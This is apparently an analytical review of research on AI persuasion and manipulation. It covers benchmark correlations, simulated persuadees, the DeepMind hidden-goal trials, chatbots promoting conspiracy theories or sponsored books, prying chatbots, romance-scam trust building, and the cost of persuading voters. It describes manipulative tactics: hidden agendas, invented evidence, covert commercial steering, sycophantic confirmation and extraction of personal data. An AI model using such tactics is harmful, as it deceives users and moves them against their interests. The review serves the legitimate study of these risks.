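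Across the first five settings, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.055. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative as a seller. The causes of the behaviour also differed between settings. Sellers misled buyers mainly when the product was defective and telling the truth would lose the sale, while in the token game the size of the penalty for lying mattered most.

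Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate, but their evidence is too weak to show this. With only six models, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. The settings also measured different things. The debate score measured how far simulated jurors changed their minds (efficacy), while the sales score measured how often the model misled the buyer (propensity), which it could do without persuading anyone. Even so, a developer would be unwise to assume that a model that is honest as a seller will also be honest in a negotiation.

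### Simulated persuadees and real people

The most striking success rates come from tests on simulated people. In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models argue against the opinions of a simulated voter. The models succeeded in 82.2 to 98.8 per cent of conversations. But any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, so a shift from 3 to 4 on a ten-point scale counted the same as a shift from 3 to 9.

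The average shifts are easier to compare with human trials. They ranged from 2.69 to 5.21 points, or 30 to 58 per cent of the full scale. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average was 9.4 points out of 100. The gap arises partly because the models always argued against the simulated voter's opinion, and someone who starts out opposed has further to move. The most persuasive conversations in the British experiments moved initially opposed people by about 26 points, a little below the lowest average for the simulated voter.

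The earlier edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, contains a more direct comparison. The researchers tested models on 8,913 people and then on a simulated voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini, using the same nine topics and measure of success. On average, the models succeeded in 51 per cent of conversations with people and 76 per cent of those with the simulated voter. Even the figure for people probably overstates persuasion, because the report describes no control group.

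The simulated voter and people ranked the models differently. Exaggerating every model's success by the same amount would not explain this, because it would leave the order unchanged. Across the nine models in both parts of the study, the rank correlation was about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 came first in both, but GPT-4o came second with the simulated voter, succeeding 89.5 per cent of the time, and eighth with people, at 43.5 per cent. The researchers argue that the trends are similar enough for the simulation's errors to be corrected. That may be possible, but with nine models a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance.

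Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, ran MakeMePay with human targets. GPT-4o played the con artist, and 32.4 per cent of the control group agreed to pay. They compare this with the success rate of up to 57 per cent that OpenAI reported for the same model against a simulated target. The control group had only about 40 people, so the true rate could plausibly be 15 percentage points higher or lower. Participants also knew they would not lose real money. They might have been more careful with their own, in which case the simulation overstates the danger by more than these figures suggest.

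Simulated persuadees may give in so easily because training rewards language models for pleasing users, as Liu and colleagues argue. They retrained two small models on 9,566 records of how people behave, rewarding the models for keeping strongly held views. The average shift in the two models' opinions fell by 62 and 49 per cent. The persuaders had not changed, so a success rate depends on the persuadee as well as the model being tested.

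A single instruction can affect results as much as retraining. In Benign Request, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the persuadee accepted almost every request unless its prompt told it to resist. The original researchers' code included that instruction, but the prompt printed in the original paper omitted it, so anyone who rebuilt the test from that paper alone would have found that nearly every model succeeded.

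Replacing one ordinary language model with another as the persuadee made less difference. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two tests with a Claude model as the persuadee, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But the two persuadees may share faults. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a simulation that explicitly tracks the persuadee's beliefs. The ordinary model responded too strongly to a naive persuader, and the choice between the two changed the ranking of frontier models. The belief-tracking simulation also seemed more human, though another language model made that judgement.

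Simulated persuadees overreact to some kinds of persuasion and underreact to others. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people who had said online which replies changed their view. The models recognised the strongest signs of a persuasive reply, but they gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. They were also harder to persuade when they judged a conversation from outside than when they played the person in it. A test with such a persuadee could overstate the danger of a chatbot that cites false experts and understate the danger of one that makes a lonely person feel guilty. Researchers therefore can't correct the results by lowering every score by the same proportion.

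### What a low score can mean

A model may score low because it is bad at persuading. This is the most likely explanation for the smallest models, which scored near the bottom on most of the nine tests and rarely refused. Only this explanation would reassure a developer worried about misuse.

A low score can also come from refusals or corrections, as with Claude Fable 5.1 on MakeMeSay. This behavior is useful to know about in a model that ordinary users will use, but it offers little protection against someone who can remove the safeguards, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Academic researchers can at least report refusals and corrections separately from success, and OpenAI has also tested models before their final safety training.

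The test may also be unsuitable for the risk in question. In the 2026 experiments from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 was the least successful of ten models at reversing a simulated voter's opinions. In the researchers' other test, where the voter had to support or oppose a proposal, Doubao was the most successful. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.1. A developer who had run only the first test might have thought Doubao was the safest of the ten.

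Developers could check whether a test is suitable by giving its simulated persuadee some messages that have changed people's minds in experiments and some that have not. If the persuadee responds equally to both, a model's score on that test is poor evidence of how the model would affect people.

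## Evidence that AI can move people against their own interests

A changed opinion need not harm anyone, so experiments on political views provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could talk people into something bad for them. Several teams have now tested this on human participants, using different definitions of what counts as bad for someone.

### What counts as against someone's interests

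Suppose a chatbot persuades a retired teacher to move their savings from a bank account into a fund of young technology companies. There are at least four ways to judge whether the teacher acted against their own interests.

One standard is whether the teacher now believes something false, for instance that the fund has never lost money. Researchers can check that claim against the fund's record. But this standard would miss a chatbot that misleads with true statements, such as by mentioning only the fund's good years. It would also count false beliefs that don't harm the believer.

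Another test is whether the teacher loses money. Losses are easy to measure, but they depend partly on luck, since a reckless investment can pay off and a sensible one can fail. This test also misses other harms, such as a ruined friendship, and counts a gift to charity as harm to the giver.

Asking whether the teacher later regrets the decision lets the teacher judge whether it was against their interests. However, people can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly, and someone who never discovers that they were deceived may see no reason to regret their decision.

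Finally, researchers can compare the decision with preferences the teacher stated beforehand. If the teacher had said they wanted no risk, buying the fund contradicts that. But this standard would also count it as harm when the teacher changes their preferences for a good reason. For example, a teacher who learns that inflation is eroding their savings may sensibly accept more risk.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) combine some of these ideas. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They define values as lasting principles rather than passing preferences, so not every change of mind counts as harm. But lasting principles are hard to observe, especially in a single conversation.

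### The Google DeepMind study

The largest trial, published by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind in March 2026, consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Of these, 3,309 did the investment task with two invented funds, 3,603 considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, and 3,189 chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other.

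The policy and health tasks also ended with chances to act. In the policy task, people could say they would sign a petition, then give up part of a bonus (three dollars in the US) to support a campaign group. In the health task, they could ask to consult an adviser, then trade part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups and supplements did not exist.

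About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of this second group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques (explicit steering). For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information (non-explicit steering).

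The researchers counted people who already leaned towards the model's side, or were neutral, as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted people who leaned the other way as flipping if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives odds ratios compared with the cards, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
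|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy | Flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy | Agreed to sign petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy | Donated bonus | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
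| Finance | Asked for adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | Flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Paid for supplement | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

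The model changed people's beliefs more readily than it got them to risk or give up money. In the finance task, 65 per cent of those who started on the opposite side switched under explicit steering, compared with 35 per cent after reading the cards. Finance was the only task in which the model clearly raised the share of people who risked or gave up money. In the policy task, 14.7 per cent donated under explicit steering and 12.1 per cent after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

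The very high odds ratio for strengthened beliefs in finance reflects the low share among card readers as much as the model's effect. Only 17 per cent of card readers strengthened their belief in the finance task, compared with 47 per cent in policy and 58 per cent in health. When the model explicitly steered people, the shares were 49 per cent in finance, 56 per cent in policy and 59 per cent in health. The model's share was therefore lowest in finance, even though its odds ratio was highest there.

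### More manipulation without more persuasion

In the policy conversations, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies that contained a manipulative technique, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between explicit and non-explicit steering. About 40 per cent of people agreed to sign the petition under explicit steering, compared with 39 per cent under non-explicit steering.

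People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, but these are only correlations. The model might instead have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

In the health task, explicit steering changed beliefs more often than non-explicit steering on both measures. The researchers did not count manipulative techniques in those conversations. The gap could come from such techniques or from the instruction not to deceive, which applied only to non-explicit steering.

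Without instructions to manipulate, the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs about supplements (50 per cent compared with 58). Participants in the health task rated this version 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as customer reviews. The result therefore offers little reassurance about models without those safeguards, or about users who are frightened and ill.

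Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only five of 12. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to act, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But the researchers pooled the people who talked with the model and those who read the cards, so the comparisons don't show whether the model had a larger effect on Indian participants. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries.

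### Why a staked dollar is not a serious loss

The DeepMind study meets none of the four standards for acting against one's interests. The researchers assigned the model a side to argue, regardless of what suited the participant. Neither fund was the wrong choice, and the petition always matched the opinion the participant had just given. The study does show that people will act, at some small cost, on the advice of a chatbot with a hidden goal.

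Invented products make persuasion easier. Nobody has an established opinion of a fund that doesn't exist, and the researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window to look it up. The researchers had also given participants the money a few minutes earlier, and people may be far more careful with their savings than with a free dollar. On the other hand, a real fraudster can spend weeks gaining a victim's trust, whereas the model had one conversation. Because these differences have opposite effects, nobody can infer from the money staked in the study how many people would stake their savings. In Google DeepMind's own summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also warns that behaviour in the study does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

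### Bad choices in imaginary situations

Some researchers have instead built tasks in which some choices are wrong. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary dilemmas each, either about money or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a product that did not exist or one that would make the buyer dependent on it in the financial dilemmas, and blaming oneself or withdrawing from the problem in the emotional ones.

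Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI agent. One agent tried to help the participant. A second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases after talking with the second agent and 28.3 per cent after talking with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, a smaller gap.) In the emotional dilemmas, the shares were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates, which fits the DeepMind policy task's finding that more manipulation does not necessarily bring more success.

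The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the helpful agent was improving people's choices. In the financial dilemmas, it moved people to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for the manipulative agent. The gap therefore includes both the harm from the manipulative agent and the benefit from the helpful one. A third group with no adviser would have allowed the two effects to be measured separately.

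The researchers also decided which options were harmful, and participants lost nothing by choosing them. People who would check a seller's reputation before spending their own money may not bother for an imaginary purchase. Most participants did not seem to realise what the agent was doing, though. About 87 per cent of those who discussed money with the second agent called it helpful, and only 13 per cent mentioned, unprompted, that it might have a motive of its own.

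### Arguing for conspiracy theories

False belief is the easiest of the four standards to test. The earlier studies tested whether a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against a theory that the participant had named and felt unsure about. The four experiments included 3,996 Americans. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

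The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, so its safeguards did not stop it from promoting conspiracy theories.

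No group in these experiments had a neutral chat. Because the researchers randomly assigned the direction of the argument, the gap of almost 26 points between the two groups is solid evidence that the conversations affected belief. The claim that the model was about equally good at spreading and correcting false beliefs is less secure, because it is true only if belief would otherwise have stayed the same. The researchers base this assumption on earlier studies in which control groups hardly changed. The assumption is reasonable, but participants in the 2024 studies were already believers, and people who are unsure may change more on their own.

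The averages also don't show that large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against the theory. Of these people, 16 per cent moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it moved at least 40 points towards it.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by only about 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by about 11. One reason for the smaller rise is that the model did not argue for the theory in roughly 15 per cent of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before, but it still raised belief by combining true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, so checking each claim separately would have found few errors.

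The last experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points, because it usually ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it. Claude was more persuasive than Gemini, although the fact-check rated 41 per cent of Claude's claims for the theories as false, compared with 89 per cent of Gemini's. GPT-5.2's result shows that a developer can train a capable model to resist this use, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.2 lacks the ability.

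Stronger belief did not clearly lead people to spread the theory. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. After Claude argued for the theory, the percentage willing to post in its favour rose by 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. Across all the models, arguing against a theory cut that percentage by 23.9 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

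The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Outside an experiment, however, a person spreading the theory would not follow it with a correction.

### Steering purchases

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a more ordinary conflict of interest in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which a shopping assistant secretly works for the seller. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles, and told them they would receive it. They had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time.

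When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. When they used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. The share rose to 61.2 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books. The five models tested were about equally effective at this.

Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered the share only to 55.5 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced the share more, to 40.7 per cent, because the chatbot promoted the books less strongly. But only 15 per cent of participants in that group noticed any bias. Much of the steering seems to have come from how the chatbot treated the other books. Sponsored books did best in conversations where it attached warnings to the others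 or described them flatly.

To see whether people valued the books they had chosen, the researchers offered them a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the groups that had talked with a chatbot that promoted sponsored books, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points.

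Judged by regret, the chatbot harmed few people, and some of that regret may have been annoyance at the trick rather than disappointment with the book. Buyers also had little to regret, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and they were as good as the others on average. A shop that used the same chatbot to sell its worst books would do more harm, though those books might also be harder to sell.

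### Drawing out secrets and building trust

People can also act against their own interests by revealing too much about themselves. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots based on three open models. One type of chatbot behaved normally, a second asked for personal details outright, and a third answered the user's question before asking for them. The fourth offered sympathy and told short stories about other people's experiences to encourage users to share their own.

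More than 90 per cent of people who talked with one of the prying chatbots revealed something personal, while 24 per cent did so on an optional form offering a more personalised chat. Part of that gap may be because the form was easy to skip, rather than because the chatbots were persuasive. The most common disclosures were mild, such as age, hobbies and country.

The blunter chatbots collected the most information, but people trusted them less and lied to them more. Of the 40 confirmed cases of false information, 33 involved the two blunter types and four involved the sympathetic one. Participants rated the sympathetic chatbot as no less trustworthy than the normal one. A fraudster may find a little true information from an unsuspecting person more useful than many invented answers.

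Fraudsters also rely on trust that builds over days or weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend or court someone online before persuading them to invest in a fake scheme. In its experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that sent messages in bursts, made typing errors and waited before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

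Ten of the 22 installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. With so few volunteers, the gap would have closed if a handful had decided differently. The apps also differed, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training rather than professional criminals. Even so, the AI kept up a false identity for a week, and volunteers sent it most of their messages. That may be enough for a scam to work. The 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that junior workers build the trust and then hand the victim to a senior colleague, who takes the money. An AI could do the first part without asking for money.

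### Reports of harm outside experiments

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to search for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or acted against their own values. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about one in 2,000) and signs of actions against users' values in 0.018 per cent.

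In some conversations, users came to believe they were victims of a conspiracy after Claude repeatedly confirmed their suspicions, and they appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended, so a test based on regret would have missed them. Other users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it, often complaining that "it wasn't me".

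In most of these cases, the user asked for confirmation and the model gave it. This does not fit the usual definition of persuasion, because nobody was trying to change the user's mind. The cases still matter for persuasion risk because they suggest how far some people will follow a chatbot that agrees with them, and a manipulator could instruct a model to agree with its users. Users also rated conversations with a higher potential for this kind of harm more favourably than average, so a developer can't rely on users' approval to find the problem.

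The percentages count conversations rather than people, so they are not rates of harm among users. They also miss anyone who was harmed and did not tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are probably higher. But the true figures could also be lower, because the language model may have flagged harmless conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would account for the figure for distorted beliefs.

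A transcript cannot prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Someone who already suspects their neighbours of spying may look for a chatbot that agrees, and might have ended the same friendships without one. Individual reports of delusions after months of conversation with an AI have the same weakness. They show that the two can occur together and may reveal a danger that no experiment has looked for, but nobody knows what would have happened to those people without the AI.

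Following people over time helps only a little in establishing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using the characters for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But loneliness could also be the reason they kept using the service. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but couldn't observe how the missing people were doing.

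There is also some experimental evidence that people follow a chatbot's advice in their own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites experiments in which flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately towards others. The first study suggests that people will act on AI advice about more than invented funds, though following advice is harmful only if the advice is bad.

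### The experiment nobody can run

To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to a chatbot that spent weeks trying to take their savings, then compare their finances with a control group's. If the chatbot succeeded, the researchers would have harmed their own participants. Participants could not give informed consent without learning that the chatbot meant to defraud them, which would put them on guard. Researchers could promise to repay any losses, but participants who knew of the promise would have less reason to be careful, and those who didn't would still suffer the distress of losing money.

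Researchers therefore add safeguards, and each one removes part of what they want to measure. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable. Gressel and colleagues limited the deception to a week, screened for severe distress and replaced theft with a harmless app. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs. Such experiments would be closer to the real danger, but researchers would still have to limit the harm to participants.

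Participants in these trials risked at most a few dollars supplied by the researchers, a free book, or some personal details. The effects varied widely. Compared with the cards, about ten more people in every 100 staked a dollar after talking with a model under explicit steering. Compared with the search page, about 39 more in every 100 chose a sponsored book. None of the trials showed a model getting people to hand over their own savings, cut off a friend or break the law.

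Researchers know even less about how long such effects last. Those who deceive participants have to tell them the truth afterwards, usually within minutes, and in the conspiracy experiments doing so eliminated the effect. In the British experiments on political opinions, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, but those participants had not learned in the meantime that the chatbot had tricked them. The only evidence on deceived people who were never told the truth comes from transcripts and case reports, which have no control group.

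## From a measured effect to an estimate of harm

Suppose a developer finds that a conversation with its model changes the votes of 3 per cent of participants. That result applies to people who talked to the model, usually because researchers paid them to. To estimate harm, the developer also needs to know how many people a persuader could reach, how many of them would engage, how long the changes would last, and how much opponents and other information would counteract them.

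### From a million offers to 300 votes

Imagine that a campaign offers 1,000,000 voters a conversation with its chatbot, and 2 per cent accept. If the conversation changes 3 per cent of those 20,000 people's votes, it gains 600 votes. If half of the changes last until election day, 300 remain. The full calculation is:

votes changed = people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share that lasts × share that opponents leave in place

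In the example, this gives 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.5 × 1 = 300 votes. The final 1 means that opponents win back none of these voters. If they won back two-thirds, 100 votes would remain. The last two terms can overlap, because people who answer a follow-up survey a month later have usually heard the other side by then. A developer who takes the lasting share from such a survey should therefore count only the extra opposition that the campaign itself would provoke in the final term.

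Doubling any term doubles the result, so a term's importance depends on how much it could realistically change. The table varies one term at a time, using illustrative values.

| Term | Example | Lower value | Votes | Higher value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 30 | 50,000,000 | 15,000 |
| Share who engage | 2% | 0.2% | 30 | 20% | 3,000 |
| Effect on those who engage | 3% | 1% | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
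| Share that lasts | 50% | 10% | 60 | 100% | 600 |
| Share that opponents leave in place | 100% | One third | 100 | 100% | 300 |

Reach and engagement have the most room to grow. Perfect persistence would only double the result, whereas a campaign might reach 50 times as many people. In their paper on expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is each time someone sees it. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises persuasion research for concentrating on the effect per person.

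Multiplying the terms can give the wrong estimate when they depend on one another. Suppose the campaign doubles engagement to 4 per cent by offering a small payment, but the extra 20,000 people are less interested and only half as likely to change their vote. The campaign would then gain 450 lasting votes instead of 600.

### When 300 people matter

Switching 300 votes would not change the result of most national elections, but it could have changed the US presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If 300 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, the margin would have moved by 600 and Gore would have won. The same 300 switches spread across the country would almost certainly have had no effect.

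Harm from fraud adds up regardless of where the victims live. If the 300 people each lost $5,000 to a fraudster, the total loss would be $1.5 million. If they instead joined a violent group, one of them could be enough to cause severe harm. A developer therefore can't convert a persuasion score into a level of risk without specifying the use, and the other terms will also differ between uses.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

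Few researchers have measured how often people would encounter AI persuasion in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what might happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to favour a policy. The study was partly a response to events in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball.

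The researchers built an AI assistant and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

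Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Stealth persuasion shifted that vote by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

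The stealth effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the assistant's home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the assistant had no effect on the 40 per cent who never saw a mention, its average effect on the others was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is weaker than a whole conversation about the subject, and the effects of some remarks had weeks to fade before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately.

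Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Their evidence supports this for a secretly biased assistant's effect on each user. But a company with 100 million users would change a million people's opinions if it moved 1 per cent of them. It is uncertain whether a company could do this, because the estimate is compatible with no effect and most users would have less contact with the assistant than the paid participants did. The researchers also chose basic income partly because many Americans have no firm opinion on it.

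The experiment is less informative about campaigns and fraudsters. They can raise the subject themselves instead of waiting for a natural opening, but they first have to get someone to talk to them.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Campaigns pay for people's attention, so comparing costs is one way to combine exposure and persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In its survey experiments, conversations with Claude models and videos made by people were about equally persuasive. In the experiment with a follow-up, both raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points a month later.

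The researchers then estimated what it would cost to get people to watch an advertisement or talk with a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, first offering no payment and then offering a dollar, and they priced conversations on the survey website Prolific.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
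|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Unpaid chat, recruited on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Paid chat, recruited on Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid chat, recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changes their view of a policy. Changing that person's choice of candidate would probably cost more.

The chatbots look cheaper because the researchers assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect in the real world, while advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of the effect measured in a survey. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive in the real world, where people may ignore it. The lowest answer was 1 per cent and the median was 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14 per cent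 to chatbots would raise their cost to between about $340 and $530.

At these prices, even the cheapest chatbot method beats advertising only if a conversation keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its survey effect as an advertisement does. Some difference is plausible, because a person typing replies is paying attention. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, partly because people recruited on Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those recruited on Meta.

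The estimate also depends on the price of advertising. The researchers used $50 per thousand views, based on campaign costs in 2024, although Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. Even at $8.10 and the most pessimistic figure of 1 per cent, advertising would cost about $16 per persuaded voter.

Newer models have made chatbots more competitive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a video of a person arguing for lower college fees raised support by 13.5 points, compared with 20.3 for the average chatbot. If the lasting effect of a conversation has also grown by about half since the earlier study, the cheapest chatbot method would now cost about $32 per persuaded voter. That improvement is small compared with the uncertainty about how much of either effect would remain outside a survey.

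Recruiting enough people is another problem. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If that rate held for 130 million American adults, a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, compared with 21,000 from a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people. But the rate might well be lower for a campaign, because a university placed the Meta advertisements and people may be less willing to talk with a campaign's chatbot.

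### The argument from scale

If reach matters so much, cheap persuasion of ordinary quality that reaches many people may be more dangerous than brilliant persuasion that reaches few. With the other terms as in the first example, a chatbot that changes 1 per cent of votes and reaches ten million people gains 1,000 lasting votes, while one that changes 10 per cent but reaches only 100,000 people gains 100. *Artificial Influence* (2023) made an early version of this argument, suggesting that AI could persuade millions of people directly and quickly, with almost no human persuaders.

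One reply is that attention is scarce however cheap messages become. In the Prolific estimate, running the model accounts for only about five cents of the $2.39 that a conversation costs, so a free model would lower the cost per persuaded voter only from about $48 to $47. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI made a similar point about covert campaigns in 2024, according to LAist. He said AI helps propagandists produce more content but doesn't get it in front of people in a credible way. Hackenburg and colleagues add that many platforms use identity checks to limit access, and that these will probably get stricter as AI improves.

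This reply is much weaker when conversation is the main expense. Using a model for the slow work of building trust in a romance scam could save a criminal far more than five cents. It also doesn't apply to companies whose chatbots already have people's attention, although the experiment with the biased assistant suggests that these companies would find it hard to use that attention for political persuasion without being obvious.

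Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. If two parties use equally persuasive chatbots to reach similar voters, the net effect on the election could be close to zero even if both change many minds. But this requires opponents to have comparable access to voters and to know that there is something to answer, and fraud victims rarely hear from an opposing side. AI may also replace other persuasion instead of adding to it. If a chatbot with an effect of 20.3 points replaces the video about college fees, which had an effect of 13.5 points, it adds only 6.8 points.

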